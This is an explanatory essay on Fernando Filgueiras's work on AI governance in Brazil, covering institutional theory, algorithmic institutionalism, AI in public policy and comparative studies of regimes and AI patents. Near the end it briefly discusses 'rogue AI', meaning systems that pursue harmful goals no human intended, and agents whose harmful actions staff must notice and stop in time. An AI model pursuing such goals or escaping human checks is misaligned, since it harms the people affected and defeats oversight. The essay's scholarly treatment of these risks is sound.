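# Fernando Filgueiras on AI governance and the politics of algorithms in Brazil

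## Filgueiras's career and the theory of institutions behind the work

Fernando Filgueiras is a Brazilian political scientist who studies how governments use algorithms and how societies can govern them. An algorithm is a set of steps that a computer follows to sort, rank, predict or decide. Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to systems that do this with some independence, often after learning from data. Filgueiras approaches both through the study of institutions, the lasting rules and practices that define what people in given roles may, must or must not do. He asks which rules govern algorithms and what happens when algorithms set rules for people. This work builds on theory that political scientists and economists developed between the 1940s and the 1990s, and on a short book, *Governance for the Digital World* by Filgueiras and Almeida (2021). A later, longer book, *Algorithmic Institutionalism*,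 is devoted to the idea that algorithms work as institutions, and several studies apply the theory to Brazilian digital government.

Filgueiras received a master's degree from the Universidade Federal de Minas Gerais (UFMG) in 2003 and a doctorate in political science from IUPERJ, a research institute in Rio de Janeiro, in 2007, according to the CV that the Ministério da Educação published as *Fernando de Barros Filgueiras* (2026). Filgueiras held a post at UFMG from 2009 to 2022, including two years as head of the Faculty of Philosophy and Human Sciences, and was also director of research and graduate studies at ENAP, the federal school of public administration, from 2016 to 2018. Since February 2022, Filgueiras has been a professor at the Universidade Federal de Goiás (UFG). *Fernando Filgueiras*, a biography from the electronic government conference series ICEGOV, also lists teaching in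 ENAP's professional doctorate and an affiliation with the Ostrom Workshop at Indiana University, where much of the theory discussed below originated.

In July 2024 Filgueiras joined the Ministry of Education as director of strategic information and innovation. In December 2025 the title changed to director of innovation, digital strategy and knowledge. The Presidência da República restructured the ministry that same month, in *Decreto nº 12.769, de 5 de dezembro de 2025* (2025), so the job may be much the same under a new name. The CV listed the post as current on 13 January 2026, the latest public confirmation. Filgueiras therefore works inside the administration that is the subject of the research, and in a ministry whose field now includes AI policy. In November 2026 the federal government set national guidelines for AI in schools and universities, as Agência Gov reported in *Governo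 do Brasil estabelece diretrizes para uso responsável da IA na educação* (2026). The post gives Filgueiras inside knowledge of how a ministry buys and runs software, but also reasons to go easy on an employer, and both are relevant to reading the later work on Brazil. *Governance for the Digital World* came out before the ministry post, though after the years at ENAP.

### What an institution is and how it works on people

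Filgueiras and Almeida define an institution as a set of organised rules and practices, supported by shared meanings and resources, that stays much the same when individuals come and go or outside circumstances change. Their wording is close to that of James March and Johan Olsen, who helped make institutions central to political science again in the 1980s. A tax office fits the definition because its audits can continue in the same form after every auditor has retired. The definition covers informal norms as well as law, so an unwritten custom also fits.

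People rely on institutions partly because their minds are limited. Herbert Simon, who began as a student of public administration, argued from the 1940s onwards that real decision-makers lack the information, time and mental capacity to compare every option, a condition he called "bounded rationality". They take the first option they find that is good enough, which he called "satisficing". An officer with two hundred benefit claims to process checks each one against a short list of criteria that the institution supplies, rather than working out the best possible use of the budget. Rules also change people's incentives. *Institutional analysis* uses the example of a rule on who may harvest a shared resource, which gives those allowed to harvest it a strong reason to invest in looking after it.

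March and Olsen added that people decide in two different ways. Under the *logic of consequences*, a person compares the expected advantages and disadvantages of each option. Under the *logic of appropriateness*, a person asks what kind of situation this is, what their role in it is, and what someone in that role ought to do. Suppose the head of an agency must decide whether to publish the criteria behind an automated decision. Under the first logic, the head weighs the embarrassment of publishing them against the chance of a penalty for withholding them. Under the second, the head publishes them because public servants have a duty to explain their decisions to citizens, and might do so even if no penalty were likely.

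In *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom supplied a method that helps show which of these a given rule relies on by breaking the rule into parts. For example, this invented rule has five parts: "Agencies must publish the criteria of an automated benefit decision within 30 days, or the decision is void."

| Part | Question | In the invented rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Who? | Agencies |
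| Deontic | May, must or must not? | Must |
| Aim | Do what? | Publish the criteria of an automated benefit decision |
| Condition | When, where or how? | Within 30 days |
| Or else | What follows a breach? | The decision is void |

A statement with all five parts is a rule in Crawford and Ostrom's sense. Without the last row, it is a norm, meaning that agencies ought to publish but face no particular consequence if they don't. Without "must" as well, it is a shared strategy, which agencies follow because each finds it prudent and expects the others to follow it too.

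The "or else" must meet a stricter test than it would in ordinary speech. People must have agreed on the penalty beforehand, and another rule or norm must assign someone to impose it. The invented rule fails this test because it doesn't assign a court or audit office to declare decisions void. The table makes it easier to see a second fault, which is that if the agency had *granted* the benefit, voiding the decision would penalize the claimant for the agency's silence.

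Crawford and Ostrom see institutions as enduring regularities in how people act in situations structured by rules, norms, shared strategies and the physical world. March and Olsen put more weight on roles and meanings. Filgueiras and Almeida cite Ostrom alongside March and Olsen for a single definition. The combination describes a government office well enough, but it doesn't explain why anyone obeys. That question matters in practice when the actor is a company with more money and more engineers than its overseers.

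### The argument of *Governance for the Digital World*

Palgrave Macmillan published *Governance for the Digital World: Neither More State nor More Market* in October 2020, with 2021 as the copyright year. Filgueiras's co-author on the 117-page book, Virgílio Almeida, is a computer scientist who was Brazil's national secretary for information technology policies from 2011 to 2015 and chaired the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) from 2011 to 2016. They call their answers "still initial and provocative" and present the book as conceptual work. It offers reasons and designs but does not test whether the designs succeed.

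They start with power, arguing that influence in industrial society came from making and controlling things and now comes from making and controlling information. A few companies use proprietary algorithms, whose effects most people cannot discern, to set the terms on which people reach markets and audiences. Governments use predictive software to estimate the risk a prisoner poses, handle immigration cases and identify children who may need protection. The big technology companies and governments also form one network of influence, so it is doubtful that either can check the other.

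The book argues against leaving matters to the market because the companies that would police themselves have turned information into a commodity and profit from the influence it brings. It also argues against state command, partly because digital services operate across borders and are ordered largely by technical standards and habit. One of its examples of an institution that governs without being a state is ICANN, which coordinates internet names and addresses. The book's other objection to state command is that it is dangerous. Rafael Evangelista (2021), an anthropologist who reviewed the book, offers China as the country that comes closest to dictating terms to technology companies, and notes that its people still face indiscriminate surveillance and algorithmic discrimination. A government that puts its services online gathers data on its citizens and comes to resemble a platform itself.

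Filgueiras and Almeida then borrow a model from ecology. In Garrett Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), herders share a pasture and each gains by adding animals. Suppose there are ten herders, and each additional cow earns its owner 1 but does 3 worth of damage, shared equally among all ten. The owner comes out ahead by 0.7 and adds the cow, although the group loses 2. If all ten do the same, each ends up 2 worse off. Filgueiras and Almeida treat misinformation, targeted political advertising, extremist videos and biased algorithms as pollution of a similar shared resource. A false story that spreads widely earns advertising money for the platform that carries it, while the damage to public knowledge falls on everyone. Almeida, Filgueiras and Francisco Gaetani also made the tragedy of the commons the theme of a 2020 magazine column on digital governance.

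Greco and Floridi had already applied Hardin's argument to the digital environment in *The tragedy of the digital commons*. They worried about opening and enlarging that environment improperly as more people came online, while Filgueiras and Almeida worry more about the few who control it.

The comparison with grazing fits data poorly, because a thousand people can copy the same data set and leave it intact, whereas grass that one cow eats is gone for the others. *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common* (2022) adds that extra users can raise the value of a digital commons, because they make it more likely that somebody will maintain it. The labour and computing power for maintenance are scarce, and free-riding on them is a real problem. The pollution version of the argument is therefore much stronger, since overuse can erode trust in what one reads but cannot use up a data file. The weaker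 version appears in *Designing data policy and governance for smart cities*, an essay Filgueiras wrote with Barbara Silva, which counts "overharvesting data" among the dilemmas of city governments. The harms they describe (surveillance, exclusion, private capture of public data) are serious, but they affect people and do not deplete the data.

Hardin's remedies were state control or private property. Ostrom's fieldwork on fisheries, forests and irrigation showed that users often manage a commons themselves, which makes the book's middle course plausible. Filgueiras and Almeida propose an international arrangement that includes governments, companies, civil society and technical bodies. Regulation imposes duties such as disclosure, networks coordinate among organisations at several levels, and the participants make and revise part of the rules themselves. The structure is *polycentric*, meaning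 it has many centres of decision with overlapping remits and no central authority over them. The Brazilian precedent is CGI.br, which brings together government, business, academics and civil society and which Evangelista cites as a success.

Evangelista finds the proposals well specified, and the part on algorithmic transparency supports this judgment. The authors argue that publishing source code would not be enough, because a system that learns can change its own variables and even specialists cannot follow layers of interacting software. Simon's bounded rationality applies here too, this time to the overseer, who cannot take everything in. The authors ask instead for explanations that people can use, covering where the data came from, which variables counted, how the system classifies and predicts, and why it reached a particular decision. A user could then learn which variables led a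 social network to recommend a certain video. They also ask for supervision by independent parties.

The book also distinguishes governing *with* digital technology from governing digital technology, and gives each a chapter. An agency does the first when it uses software to select benefit recipients, and a legislature does the second when it requires the agency to explain the selection. Often one government does both, and then its wish for faster services conflicts with its duty to restrain the tools that deliver them.

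### Who enforces the rules against a dominant platform?

Filgueiras and Silva list eight design principles found in Ostrom's successful commons: clear boundaries, a fair match of costs and benefits, users who make their own rules, regular monitoring, graduated sanctions, ways to settle conflicts, at least minimal recognition by government, and nested layers of organisation. Herders who share a pasture can count one another's cows, and a herder who cheats still has to live among the neighbours. On a large platform, the company holds the records needed for monitoring, and ordinary users can threaten it with little more than leaving.

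The two authors also borrow Ostrom's distinction between three levels of rules. Operational rules govern daily conduct, collective-choice rules determine who makes and applies the operational ones, and constitutional rules determine who may take part in that choice and how the arrangement can change. A platform company largely controls all three within its own service. It writes the terms of use, interprets them, and decides whether anyone else can take part in those decisions. Self-government in Ostrom's sense requires users to already hold some of that authority.

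Evangelista sees this inequality of power as a central problem of any forum that brings all parties together. The review's cautionary example is the European Union, where civil society organisations take money from the companies they should be watching and lobby for them. Evangelista notes that Filgueiras and Almeida do not address that problem specifically. They respond to unequal power more generally, with conditions for real collaboration, transparency, and many overlapping centres of decision, so that capturing one does not give control of the others. Overlap may well make capture harder, but it also gives a company with offices in every capital more places to appeal, and such a company can afford to attend more meetings than a consumer group can.

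Transparency helps with monitoring but does not penalize violations. A company that follows the logic of consequences will disclose what it must when the expected penalty exceeds the gain from secrecy, so somebody has to be able to impose that penalty. A company that follows the logic of appropriateness might disclose out of duty, but the authors' own account of firms that trade in information and influence gives little reason to expect this. The CGI.br precedent also suggests that state authority is needed. The committee was very important to the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 law on rights and duties online, but Congress had to make the text binding. "Neither more state" is therefore hard to accept literally. It is easier to defend as a claim that the state should not write the rules alone, though courts and regulators would still enforce them.

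Filgueiras and Silva partly take this position when they call for regulatory structures to handle contracts with technology companies and for local governments able to manage their own data and infrastructure. They also concede that Ostrom's framework is poorly suited to legislative and bureaucratic rule-making, which produces most binding law on platforms. In *Evaluating digital governance strategies*, Almeida leaves open whether the platforms' own policies or national legislation should regulate content moderation, proposes comparing the net benefits of each, and observes that hardly anyone has systematically evaluated whether digital governance policies work.

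Evangelista's is the only substantial review of the book. Under the heading "Reviews", the publisher prints endorsements from the political scientist B. Guy Peters, the former Dutch foreign minister Uri Rosenthal and the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf, who is a vice president of Google. Filgueiras and Silva report that Google also has a cloud contract with the Brazilian federal government for Gov.br, the portal citizens use for public services. A government in that position can write conditions into the contract and threaten to drop the supplier, but how believable the threat is depends on whether it could run the portal without that supplier.

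## How AI systems take part in government decisions

A government that runs its own software still has to decide how much weight to give the software's output. Filgueiras has approached this problem in three ways. In 2021, he described AI as an oracle whose messages officials must interpret. A 2023 book he wrote with two co-authors treats the algorithm as an institution in its own right, and a short 2025 book treats AI as an instrument that changes what officials know.

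### Software as an oracle

Filgueiras (2021), in *Inteligencia Artificial en la administración pública*, begins with the oracle at Delphi, where the Greeks sought Apollo's advice through a priestess, the Pythia. Before the battle of Salamis, she gave a discouraging reply, then an ambiguous one that needed interpreting. Filgueiras writes that a man called Timon interpreted it, after which Themistocles fought and the Greeks won. In Herodotus, the source of the story, Timon only advises the Athenian envoys to ask again. The professional interpreters took the second reply as a warning against a sea battle, but Themistocles persuaded the Athenians that it foretold their enemies' defeat. Herodotus's version suits Filgueiras's argument better, because the Athenians settled the prediction's meaning through political debate.

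Filgueiras calls AI systems the "new Pythias" of public administration. Government managers under pressure to save money adopt them by a logic of consequences, seeking faster service, lower costs, greater accuracy and new capacities. But people also judge public decisions by a logic of appropriateness, which includes values such as racial and gender equality. A system can therefore do what its buyers wanted and still give results that the public rejects. Filgueiras calls such results ambiguous, because people value the same output differently and somebody has to interpret it. Ambiguity also arises during design. Officials often define problems badly, and data analysts don't share their background, so the analysts may build a precise solution to the wrong problem.

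The article's main example is a system that processes large volumes of data to decide who can receive a social benefit. The system determines who has access to a right, and where, when and how. These are parts of a rule in Crawford and Ostrom's grammar. Suppose, with invented figures, that it handles 10,000 applications and gets 95 per cent right. If 400 of the 500 mistakes fall on the 1,000 applicants who work informally and leave few records, the error rate is 40 per cent for them and about 1 per cent for everyone else. A budget office could reasonably call this a success, but an official with a duty to treat equal claims equally could not. They disagree about which errors matter, and more computing power won't settle that. The designers already took a position on it when they chose what to count as a good result.

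Filgueiras wants institutions that reconcile the two logics and sets out five requirements for such institutions. The right-hand column below shows how each requirement applies to the benefits example.

| Requirement | What it involves | In the benefits example |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative decisions on adoption | Officials, designers and affected people discuss the system in a common forum and seek consensus | Informal workers can point out the missing records before the agency signs a contract |
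| Transparency and accountability | Agencies justify decisions in terms people can follow, and somebody answers for them | A rejected applicant learns which data counted |
| Data governance | A public authority oversees how agencies collect, share and protect data | The agency needs permission to combine tax and welfare files |
| Validity and explainability | Experts check the objective, the software, the data and the accuracy, and the public can question the tool's legitimacy | Testers compare error rates between groups |
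| Algorithmic governance | Designers build in human rights and professional ethics, and managers learn the risks | The system's target includes equal treatment as well as savings |

Accountability is the hardest of these. It normally means that someone explains their conduct to a forum that can pass judgment, such as a court or a parliament. An AI system has power over decisions but isn't a person who can answer for them, and the forum may not understand it well enough to judge. Filgueiras seems to expect a narrower forum of experts to do this work with the designers and developers. This is hard to reconcile with the open forum in the first row of the table, because the people who could object to a system before its adoption would lose their place in the forum once the system began to make mistakes. The requirements are also untested. Filgueiras describes the method as bibliographic research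 in the abstract of the English version, *New Pythias of public administration* (2021), and no agency has tried all five.

One of the article's few real cases doesn't fit its definition of AI. Filgueiras excludes ordinary "if… then" programming and the automation of repetitive tasks, and reserves the term for systems that learn. Yet the article presents the 2020 grading of A-levels, the school-leaving exams in England, as an application of AI. After the pandemic stopped the exams, the regulator Ofqual took each school's past results, adjusted them for the earlier attainment of its current pupils, and gave out the resulting grades in the order in which teachers had ranked the pupils. This was a statistical model whose steps officials had fixed in advance, and it did not learn how to grade. (Scotland, which the article also mentions, has mostly different exams and used its own method.)

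The case still supports the wider argument. A pupil's grade depended partly on how earlier pupils at the same school had done, and many people thought this was improper, even if the national totals looked sensible. But a fixed formula can produce this ambiguity without machine learning, so rules that cover only AI would not apply to such formulas.

Filgueiras ties prediction to the logic of consequences because designers often build predictive systems around costs and benefits. This describes a fraud score well, but it fits language models less well. Companies also train these models on written principles about honesty, harm and the proper role of an assistant, and an agency can add its own code of conduct to the instructions. Such a model can give answers that respect a rule even when breaking it would save money, which looks more like the logic of appropriateness. A ministry may still buy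 the model to cut costs, so the claim about adoption holds, but the claim about how the systems work needs to be narrower. The model's norms also differ in origin from an official's duties, because a private company chose most of them, while the official's duties come from law and public office.

### When does an algorithm count as an institution?

In the Pythia article, institutions surround an AI system and interpret its output. The introduction to *Algorithmic Institutionalism* (Oxford University Press, December 2023) goes further and argues that algorithms change existing institutions and can also be institutions themselves, to the extent that they frame how people interact and encourage or restrict behaviour with collective results (Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida, 2023). Ricardo Fabrino Mendonça, the new co-author, is a political scientist at UFMG.

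Almeida (2024), in lecture slides also titled *Algorithmic Institutionalism*, starts from March and Olsen's definition of an institution and adds that institutions typically enable and constrain people, make conduct less variable, promote ideas of appropriate behaviour and give some people authority to decide. The three authors also tie institutions to collective decisions. Together these points give roughly four conditions: the rules are made by people, last while individuals come and go, guide what people do in particular roles, and have effects beyond the individual user.

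A household thermostat meets the first two conditions, since someone set it to turn on the heating below 20 degrees and that setting can remain after the owner is gone. But it controls a boiler and doesn't give people roles or instructions. An office thermostat that staff aren't allowed to touch comes closer to being an institution, although the institution in that case is the ban rather than the thermostat.

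A paper form for claiming a benefit meets all four conditions. Officials designed it, it survives changes of staff, it sets out what the applicant must prove and what the clerk must check, and one badly worded question can exclude thousands of people. Most of us would still call the form part of the benefits office rather than an institution. An algorithm that replaces the clerk has more power than the form because it applies the criteria as well as listing them, but it occupies a similar place. The authors reply that institutions nest inside one another, so a platform is a broad institution containing narrower algorithmic ones. This is consistent, but it would make the form an institution too, so the term would no longer identify anything special about algorithms.

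A recommender system, which ranks videos, news or possible partners for each user, is a better case for the thesis. People look at what it ranks highly, producers change their titles and topics to rise in the ranking, and together these adjustments change what the public sees. Almeida contrasts the dating service Tinder, where anyone could make the first move, with Bumble, where only women could. Bumble's rule assigns roles and permissions as a statute might, although it needs no learning algorithm. Durability is the condition that recommenders may not meet, because engineers revise the ranking code and the results differ between users.

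The legal scholar Paola Cantarini (2024), in *Algocracy, Algorithmic Institutionalism, Digital Rationality and Risks to Democracy*, doubts that the thesis holds for systems whose outputs vary as they learn from data and human feedback. March and Olsen's definition concerns procedure, so varying outputs alone do not refute the thesis. A court's verdicts differ from case to case while its procedure stays the same. The objection is stronger where retraining changes the criteria, because people then have no stable rule to learn.

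Cantarini also argues that institutions such as marriage or the Church guide people who have internalised their values, whereas many people don't know that an algorithm is assessing them. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the logic of appropriateness, because a borrower denied credit by a hidden score is constrained without having learned a role. Cantarini therefore prefers to describe an ongoing process of "institutionalization", which fits the evidence better than a yes-or-no label. A further argument is that institutions protect social life, so harmful systems may not count as institutions. This is weaker, because slavery was harmful and was still an institution in the sense political scientists use.

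Cantarini calls this critique decolonial. It includes the charge that AI systems interpret other cultures through dominant Western ideas and deepen inequalities between North and South. Most of this criticism applies to AI in general, but it also bears on the book's list of democratic values, since Indigenous communities and others who live with these systems may want a say in which values come first.

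### Predictive policing and democratic control

The book examines algorithms in public security, government platforms and recommendation systems. In predictive policing, software estimates where and when crime is likely, and commanders send patrols accordingly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (2025), Filgueiras draws on the earlier book to describe the software's recommendations as scripts for action that change the situations in which officers work.

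Those scripts can also produce the data that seem to confirm them. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a year and each patrol records ten. With six patrols in one district and four in the other, police record 60 offences and 40. If the system moves one patrol a year towards the district with more recorded crime, the figures become 70 and 30, then 80 and 20. The predictions match police records even though offending has not changed.

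Much of this arrangement is older than the software, since place-based prediction grew out of hotspot maps and COMPSTAT, a management process that makes mid-level officers answer for crime statistics in their areas. Officers who miss a crime may have to explain why they ignored the map, but they have an excuse if they followed it. The institution here is the police force's set of expectations about when to follow a prediction, and the algorithm is one part of it. Replacing the algorithm without changing those expectations might achieve little.

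Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida argue that societies can democratise algorithms as they have democratised other institutions. In Almeida's summary, algorithmic systems lack two main sources of democratic legitimacy, authorization and accountability, and reform should follow the values of participation, equality, pluralism, accountability and transparency, public debate, and freedom. The three scholars propose a network of institutions for oversight, much like the one in *Governance for the Digital World*, in which affected citizens would take part across borders.

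Almeida's most concrete example is an algorithm that gives each patient an allocation score, which may determine whether the patient survives. Participation, transparency, forecasting and auditing changed that algorithm's logic. In policing, comparable steps might be a council vote before a prediction system is bought, published criteria, and some patrols sent out at random so that auditors have records the predictions did not influence.

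Cantarini finds no practical account in the book of how anyone would monitor or enforce the democratic values. *Governance for the Digital World* has the same gap, and calling the algorithm an institution doesn't fill it. A council can vote on a system only if a law requires the police to ask for its approval. Cantarini proposes that the state require impact assessments by law.

Cantarini's complaint about authorization is less convincing. Cantarini points out that data protection laws in Brazil and the European Union already contain legal grounds for processing personal data, and asks what kind of authorization is missing. The book should have specified this, but an agency can have a legal ground for using someone's data without a public decision to let a system rank people. Cantarini also objects that the book's list of values leaves out social justice, human dignity and fundamental rights.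 Almeida's slides call for social justice in governance, though not in the list.

Edesio Fernandes (2024) is much more favourable in *Book Review- Algorithmic Institutionalism*, calling the book excellent. Fernandes adds that poverty and insecure work exclude people from digital life, and that democratising algorithms also requires democratising older national institutions. In the benefits example, an online consultation will not reach an applicant without a reliable connection, and a weak parliament will not supervise a welfare algorithm well.

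### AI as an instrument of knowledge

Filgueiras's emphasis had moved from rules to knowledge by December 2025, when Cambridge University Press published *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*. Filgueiras now calls AI an "epistemic instrument", a tool for producing and handling knowledge. Christopher Hood and Helen Margetts sort the tools of government into four kinds: a central position in information networks, legal authority, money and organisation. An agency can use AI with all four, to answer citizens, apply a regulation, manage a budget or reorganise work. AI also affects how officials understand a problem before they choose a tool.

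The central idea is *hybrid intelligence*, which combines human and machine intelligence in a structured way to perform tasks. An official asks a question, reads the system's answer, and asks a new question based on it. Filgueiras gives the example of ChatTCU, a chatbot at Brazil's federal audit court that combines the language model GPT-4 with a search of specialised knowledge from the court's auditors. It recommends or drafts material for audits, and in Filgueiras's view it standardises what auditors know. That could make their work more consistent, but it could also spread one mistake through many audits. The oracle comparison fits less well here, because an auditor who has learned the subject partly from the chatbot is a less independent interpreter than Themistocles, who could challenge the priestess's words as an outsider.

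Filgueiras admits that little is known about how officials make sense of these exchanges, and cites experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc as a sign that officials interpret automated advice through their own stereotypes. The experiments only partly support this. Dutch participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, but they treated a human expert's advice in much the same way, and the pattern did not reappear among civil servants.

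Every stage of policymaking now also involves modelling. Analysts can search social media for emerging problems, simulate options, deliver services through platforms and evaluate results as they arrive. In one of the book's cases, researchers used data from Beijing to compare city lockdown, community quarantine and route management during the COVID-19 pandemic, scoring each for effectiveness, complexity, cost and benefit, and risk. Filgueiras calls the system a success, but it could not determine how much liberty a given reduction in infections was worth. In another example, planners who model the US power grid with too little data on rural or poor communities may recommend investments that serve those communities badly.

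Choices like these give developers a part in making policy. Developers belong to what political scientists call an *instrument constituency*, a network of companies, consultants, scientists and officials who share an interest in promoting a particular tool. Filgueiras fears that such networks push government towards epistocracy, or "rule by the knowers". The book draws too simple a contrast when it labels traditional policy work democratic and modelling work epistocratic. By Filgueiras's own account, consultants and lobbyists already shape traditional policy, and a legislature could debate a model's assumptions if it had access to them.

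AI is hard to govern because the public knows much less about the tools than the people who build them, societies don't agree on the norms, and governments' usual methods of lawmaking fit the technology poorly. Filgueiras proposes keeping "humans in the loop", so that people supervise the input data, evaluate the results and redesign the system where necessary. Supporting measures include public registers of algorithms, audits, staff training and regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test a system under supervision. This list is more specific than the five requirements of 2021, though it gives little detail on which measures should come first or what they would cost.

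The book also describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which shows that having a human in the loop may guarantee little. The tax authority used a machine-learning system to flag possible fraud, and officials penalised families on mere suspicion. Debts to the agency pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty, and more than a thousand children went into foster care. Officials were in the loop throughout, since the system made recommendations to them. Human review protects families only if reviewers have the time, information and authority to reject a recommendation, and families also need a way to appeal before the agency collects the money. Filgueiras uses the case to call for experimental governance but declines to discuss whether the Dutch government acted well or badly, which is strange for someone who wants public values to guide AI.

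Filgueiras groups the risks of AI in policy into algorithmic injustice, organisational failure and "rogue AI". He discusses injustice most fully, including biased data and the lack of diversity among designers. Organisational failure includes accidents, such as when OpenAI researchers mistakenly modified a language model to produce "maximally bad output". The book also warns repeatedly about dependence on large technology companies and about officials losing control over the future they hoped to predict when they hand their analytical work to AI.

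The book contradicts itself on catastrophic risk. Filgueiras warns of "catastrophic or even existential consequences" from rogue AI, but the conclusion states that AI is "not an existential threat to humanity". Filgueiras might reconcile the two statements by arguing that the danger would come from people who use AI, as in the book's examples of election deepfakes, autonomous weapons and bioweapons. However, the book's definition of rogue AI, which follows the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also covers systems that would pursue harmful goals even if no human intended the outcome.

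The book leaves little room for that possibility because Filgueiras holds that autonomy requires consciousness and intention, and that AI has neither. But a system can pursue a target through many steps without being conscious, and the book also describes agents that act without direct human instruction. Whether or not an agent is conscious, a ministry that deploys one needs to know if its staff could notice a harmful course of action and stop it in time.

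## Political regimes and national AI strategies compared

A country's form of government may partly explain how much AI it produces. Filgueiras (2022), in *The politics of AI*, compares 30 developing countries and finds that the authoritarian ones did better at producing AI. This finding is awkward for Filgueiras, who wants to bring algorithms under democratic control. The political data come from the Bertelsmann Transformation Index (BTI), in which country experts score developing and post-communist states on democracy, the market economy and the quality of government. The study also draws on the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies that tracks national AI policies.

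There are plausible reasons for this pattern. The Strategist's *Authoritarian countries’ AI advantage* points out that firms in China and the United Arab Emirates face lax enforcement of privacy and copyright law, while their European and American rivals face lawsuits and strict compliance rules. It also says the public in such countries tends to be more enthusiastic about AI. A government with no real opposition can also fund a chosen industry for years without defending the expense. But weak privacy law is not unique to autocracies, since the United States had no general federal privacy law in these years.

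### How fuzzy-set QCA works

The study uses fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), a method for finding combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. The researcher gives each country a score from 0 to 1 on every condition, a step called calibration. A country with 0.8 on "authoritarian" is mostly but not fully authoritarian, and one with 0.5 is as much in the group as out of it. The researcher then lists the combinations in a "truth table", keeps those that regularly go with the outcome, and drops conditions that make no difference. For example, market size would be dropped if authoritarian countries with capable states succeeded whether their home market was large or small.

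Two numbers describe how well a combination fits. Let X be a country's score on the combination and Y its score on the outcome:

- Consistency = Σ min(X, Y) / Σ X
- Coverage = Σ min(X, Y) / Σ Y

The three countries below are invented.

| Country | X: authoritarian with a capable state | Y: strong AI development | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
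| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Consistency is 1.5 / 1.6, or 0.94, so the combination is close to sufficient for the outcome. Only country A lowers the consistency, because its AI development score is slightly below its score on the combination. Coverage is 1.5 / 1.9, or 0.79, so the combination accounts for about four fifths of the outcome. Researchers swap the two formulas to test whether a condition is *necessary*, which lowers the consistency in this example to 0.79.

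QCA allows for several routes to the same outcome, so even if authoritarian rule combined with a capable state is associated with AI progress, democracies may still achieve it under other conditions. The method doesn't estimate how a change of regime would affect a country's AI. It also runs short of cases as conditions are added, because each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of possible combinations. Five conditions produce 32 combinations, too many for 30 countries to cover.

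### What a second study reveals about the result

In *Running for artificial intelligence policy in G20 Countries*, Filgueiras (2022) applies the same method to large economies. He asks whether 18 policy instruments, such as project grants and public consultations, explain how many AI patents a country produced from 2015 to 2020. The 20 cases include two countries outside the G20, Spain and the Netherlands, and omit Indonesia, a member. To score each country, Filgueiras divides its patents by the American total, takes the square root and calibrates the result. The United States scores 0.95, Japan 0.53, South Korea 0.39, France 0.34, China 0.23 and Brazil 0.05. Only the first two score above 0.5, which places them more in the group of successful countries than out of it.

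Filgueiras concludes that countries with a more varied mix of instruments do better, but the evidence is weak. Project grants, networks for developers and public consultation each have a consistency of 0.88 as necessary conditions, above the article's threshold of 0.8 but below the 0.9 that many QCA researchers require. Filgueiras then calls them sufficient, which is a different claim. Eight of the ten countries with project grants score below 0.5 on patents, and the consistency of grants as a sufficient condition, calculated from the country scores, is 0.31 rather than the 1 reported in the article.

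The United States by itself accounts for the figures that make the solutions for governance and for regulation look stronger, a consistency of 0.95 and a coverage of 0.25 for each. It used many instruments and had just over half of all the patents, but it also had the world's largest technology companies, so it is impossible to separate the effect of policy from that of industry using this one case. Filgueiras concedes that the link between instruments and patents is indirect, that patent systems differ, and that state capacity and political stability also affect the results.

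The patent figures show that authoritarian countries can lead among developing countries and trail in the world as a whole. The four highest scores all belong to democracies, which seems to contradict the 30-country finding, but the BTI leaves out the long-established rich democracies. Without the rich countries, the order is China with 3,016 patents, India with 528, Russia with 190, Saudi Arabia with 189, Mexico with 54, Turkey with 10, Brazil with 9, South Africa with 4 and Argentina with none. The three clear autocracies rank above every democracy except India.

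Even among developing countries, this doesn't show that authoritarian rule causes AI progress. China's enormous market, Russia's inheritance of Soviet mathematics and Saudi Arabia's oil money could also explain their progress. Sun (2025) also uses fuzzy-set QCA, to explain why some states govern AI centrally and others don't. The conditions in that study are income per head, research capacity and the level of ethical risk. The first two are obvious alternatives to regime type as explanations of AI development.

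The OECD's patent count, which relies on a Microsoft database, puts France well ahead of China and probably misses many Chinese filings. A better count might widen the authoritarian lead. Patent counts also don't measure whether AI serves citizens, because a system for tracking a minority counts the same as one for detecting tumours. The 30-country study predates OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Large language models depend much more on computing power than most earlier systems did, so the ranking of countries may have changed since.

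### Does AI in turn weaken democracy?

Autocracy and AI may also be associated because AI makes countries less democratic. Bownds (2025), in *Why does AI hinder democratization?*, reproduces the abstract of a *PNAS* paper by Chu and colleagues, which reports that advances in AI and communication technology held back democracy in many countries over ten years. Chu and colleagues attribute this to "technology complementarity", meaning that AI is more useful to those who already have data to use with it. Rulers have administrative records on the whole population, and civil society groups usually don't. In addition to statistical tests, the paper gives a formal proof that, if this assumption holds, better technology gives rulers more control over civil society in authoritarian and fragile democratic countries.

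The argument depends heavily on this assumption. If courts stop ministries from merging their files, or if journalists can get hold of public data, the rulers' advantage shrinks. That makes data governance important for democracy as well as for efficiency. Reverse causation can't explain the clearest cases in Filgueiras's field of study, since China and Saudi Arabia were authoritarian long before they had significant AI. It is more plausible for countries near the border between democracy and autocracy.

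Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) doubt that established autocracies gain as much from AI as people assume. In *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, a comment for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, they note that recorded dissent in China has kept rising despite face recognition and automated censorship. Workers who are owed wages still have a grievance after a censor deletes their posts. Protest counts are weak evidence, however, because nobody knows how many protests there would have been without surveillance. Carrozza and colleagues accept that some would-be protesters may have stayed at home.

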